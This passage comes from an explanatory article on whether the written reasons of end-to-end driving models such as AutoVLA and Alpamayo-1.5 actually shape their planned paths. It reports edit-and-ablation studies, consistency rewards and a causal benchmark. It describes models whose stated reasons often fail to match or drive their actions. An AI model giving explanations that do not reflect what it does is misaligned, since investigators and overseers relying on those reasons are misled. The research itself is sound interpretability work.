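where D is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the average changes in metres for three models on the same set of 349 driving events:

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
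|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA needs some text to plan normally, but the decision stated in the text has much less effect. ORION, the fourth model, showed a similar pattern on another dataset. Alpamayo-1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, does respond to the content of its reasons, but even rewriting the decision moved its path only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

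A planner's small response to the text can be correct. If the text says that the road is clear but the image shows a pedestrian, a safe planner should ignore the text. An investigator then can't use the text to explain what the planner did. Some designs always rule out such an explanation. Manalu and colleagues left out the model OmniDrive because its path planner never receives the reasoning.

They also checked whether the models' unedited reasons matched their paths. When AutoVLA's reasons described a move left or right, its path ended on that side in 66 of 74 cases. But the table shows that negating its reasons hardly affects its path, which confirms that consistency and dependence are separate properties.

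The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the side stated in its reasons in 71 of 155 cases, and Alpamayo-R1's did in 59 of 121. The measure may understate how well their paths match their reasons, which often describe a small movement around an obstacle. A car that moves left around a truck may be back in the middle of its lane or following a bend to the right by the end of the path. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had received only supervised training, so its results don't show the effect of the consistency reward that NVIDIA described.

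The other way to test a reason is to change the scene and let the model respond freely. Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. In all the edited scenes they examined, the model's new reason did not mention the object, but its path did not always match the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's stated plan was to move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, its stated plan was to move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

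Foutter and colleagues instead used Google's Gemini model to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 street scenes. Alpamayo-1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 16.9% of cases and changed its path appropriately in 15.4%, but it gave a suitable reason with a matching path in only 4.6%. These figures are rough because current models may handle artificial images poorly and Gemini also judged the responses.

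The same researchers trained a model with a reward for consistency at five points, from the description of the scene to the final path. Its reason and path were both correct in 7.6% of the hazard scenes, which they describe as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, but there were so few scenes that the difference is about two. The reward had a clearer effect on 20,000 ordinary scenes, where 61.4% of outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only to follow human paths. However, the average path error grew from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Gemini judged consistency here as well, and the researchers had also used its judgments to train the reward.

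Another approach is to test whether models that answer questions about causes well also drive well. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy had almost no correlation with path error (−0.1), but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also can't show whether one model's path depends on its own reasoning. Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with contradictory ones and found that its path did not change, but they tried this on only one scene. The average change of 0.6 metres that Manalu and colleagues found over hundreds of events is better evidence.

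### Modular and end-to-end designs

Developers like stated reasons partly because they might make end-to-end models readable again. In a modular system, engineers can already correct one stage's output and run the rest, as Wang and colleagues did to find faulty modules in Autoware. Nobody has shown that stated reasons can serve the same purpose, and tests by Manalu and colleagues suggest that those of current models often can't.

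The main argument for end-to-end designs is that they drive better, because training can adjust the whole system at once and no narrow interface discards useful information. Cao and colleagues' study of camera and lidar suggests how much readable interfaces can reduce accuracy. When they combined the finished results of separate camera and lidar detectors, mean average precision was 66.7. Four systems that combine the sensors' internal features scored between 67.3 and 72.1 before any improvement. The systems differ in other ways too, so the interface may not account for the whole gap. But Wang and colleagues' method doesn't apply to the more accurate designs.

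In NVIDIA's tests on 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road 35% less often and came too close to other road users 25% less often than a version that produced only paths. Both versions are end-to-end, so the results are evidence for training a model to write reasons, not for abandoning modules. They also don't show that the reasons explain the model's actions. Learning to write reasons may improve how the network represents a scene even if the planner makes little use of them in a given case. NVIDIA describes existing end-to-end models as fragile in rare and dangerous situations, which are the ones investigators most often have to examine.

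In mixed designs such as Waymo's, the readable list of objects can have the same weakness as a stated reason. If the planner works from the embeddings, the list may show a pedestrian the planner ignored or omit one it braked for. Waymo's separate check of the planned path can use the list, so correcting an object should change the result of that check, but it may not change the path the planner proposes. Developers can test this before release by deleting a pedestrian from the list, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing which parts of the system respond.
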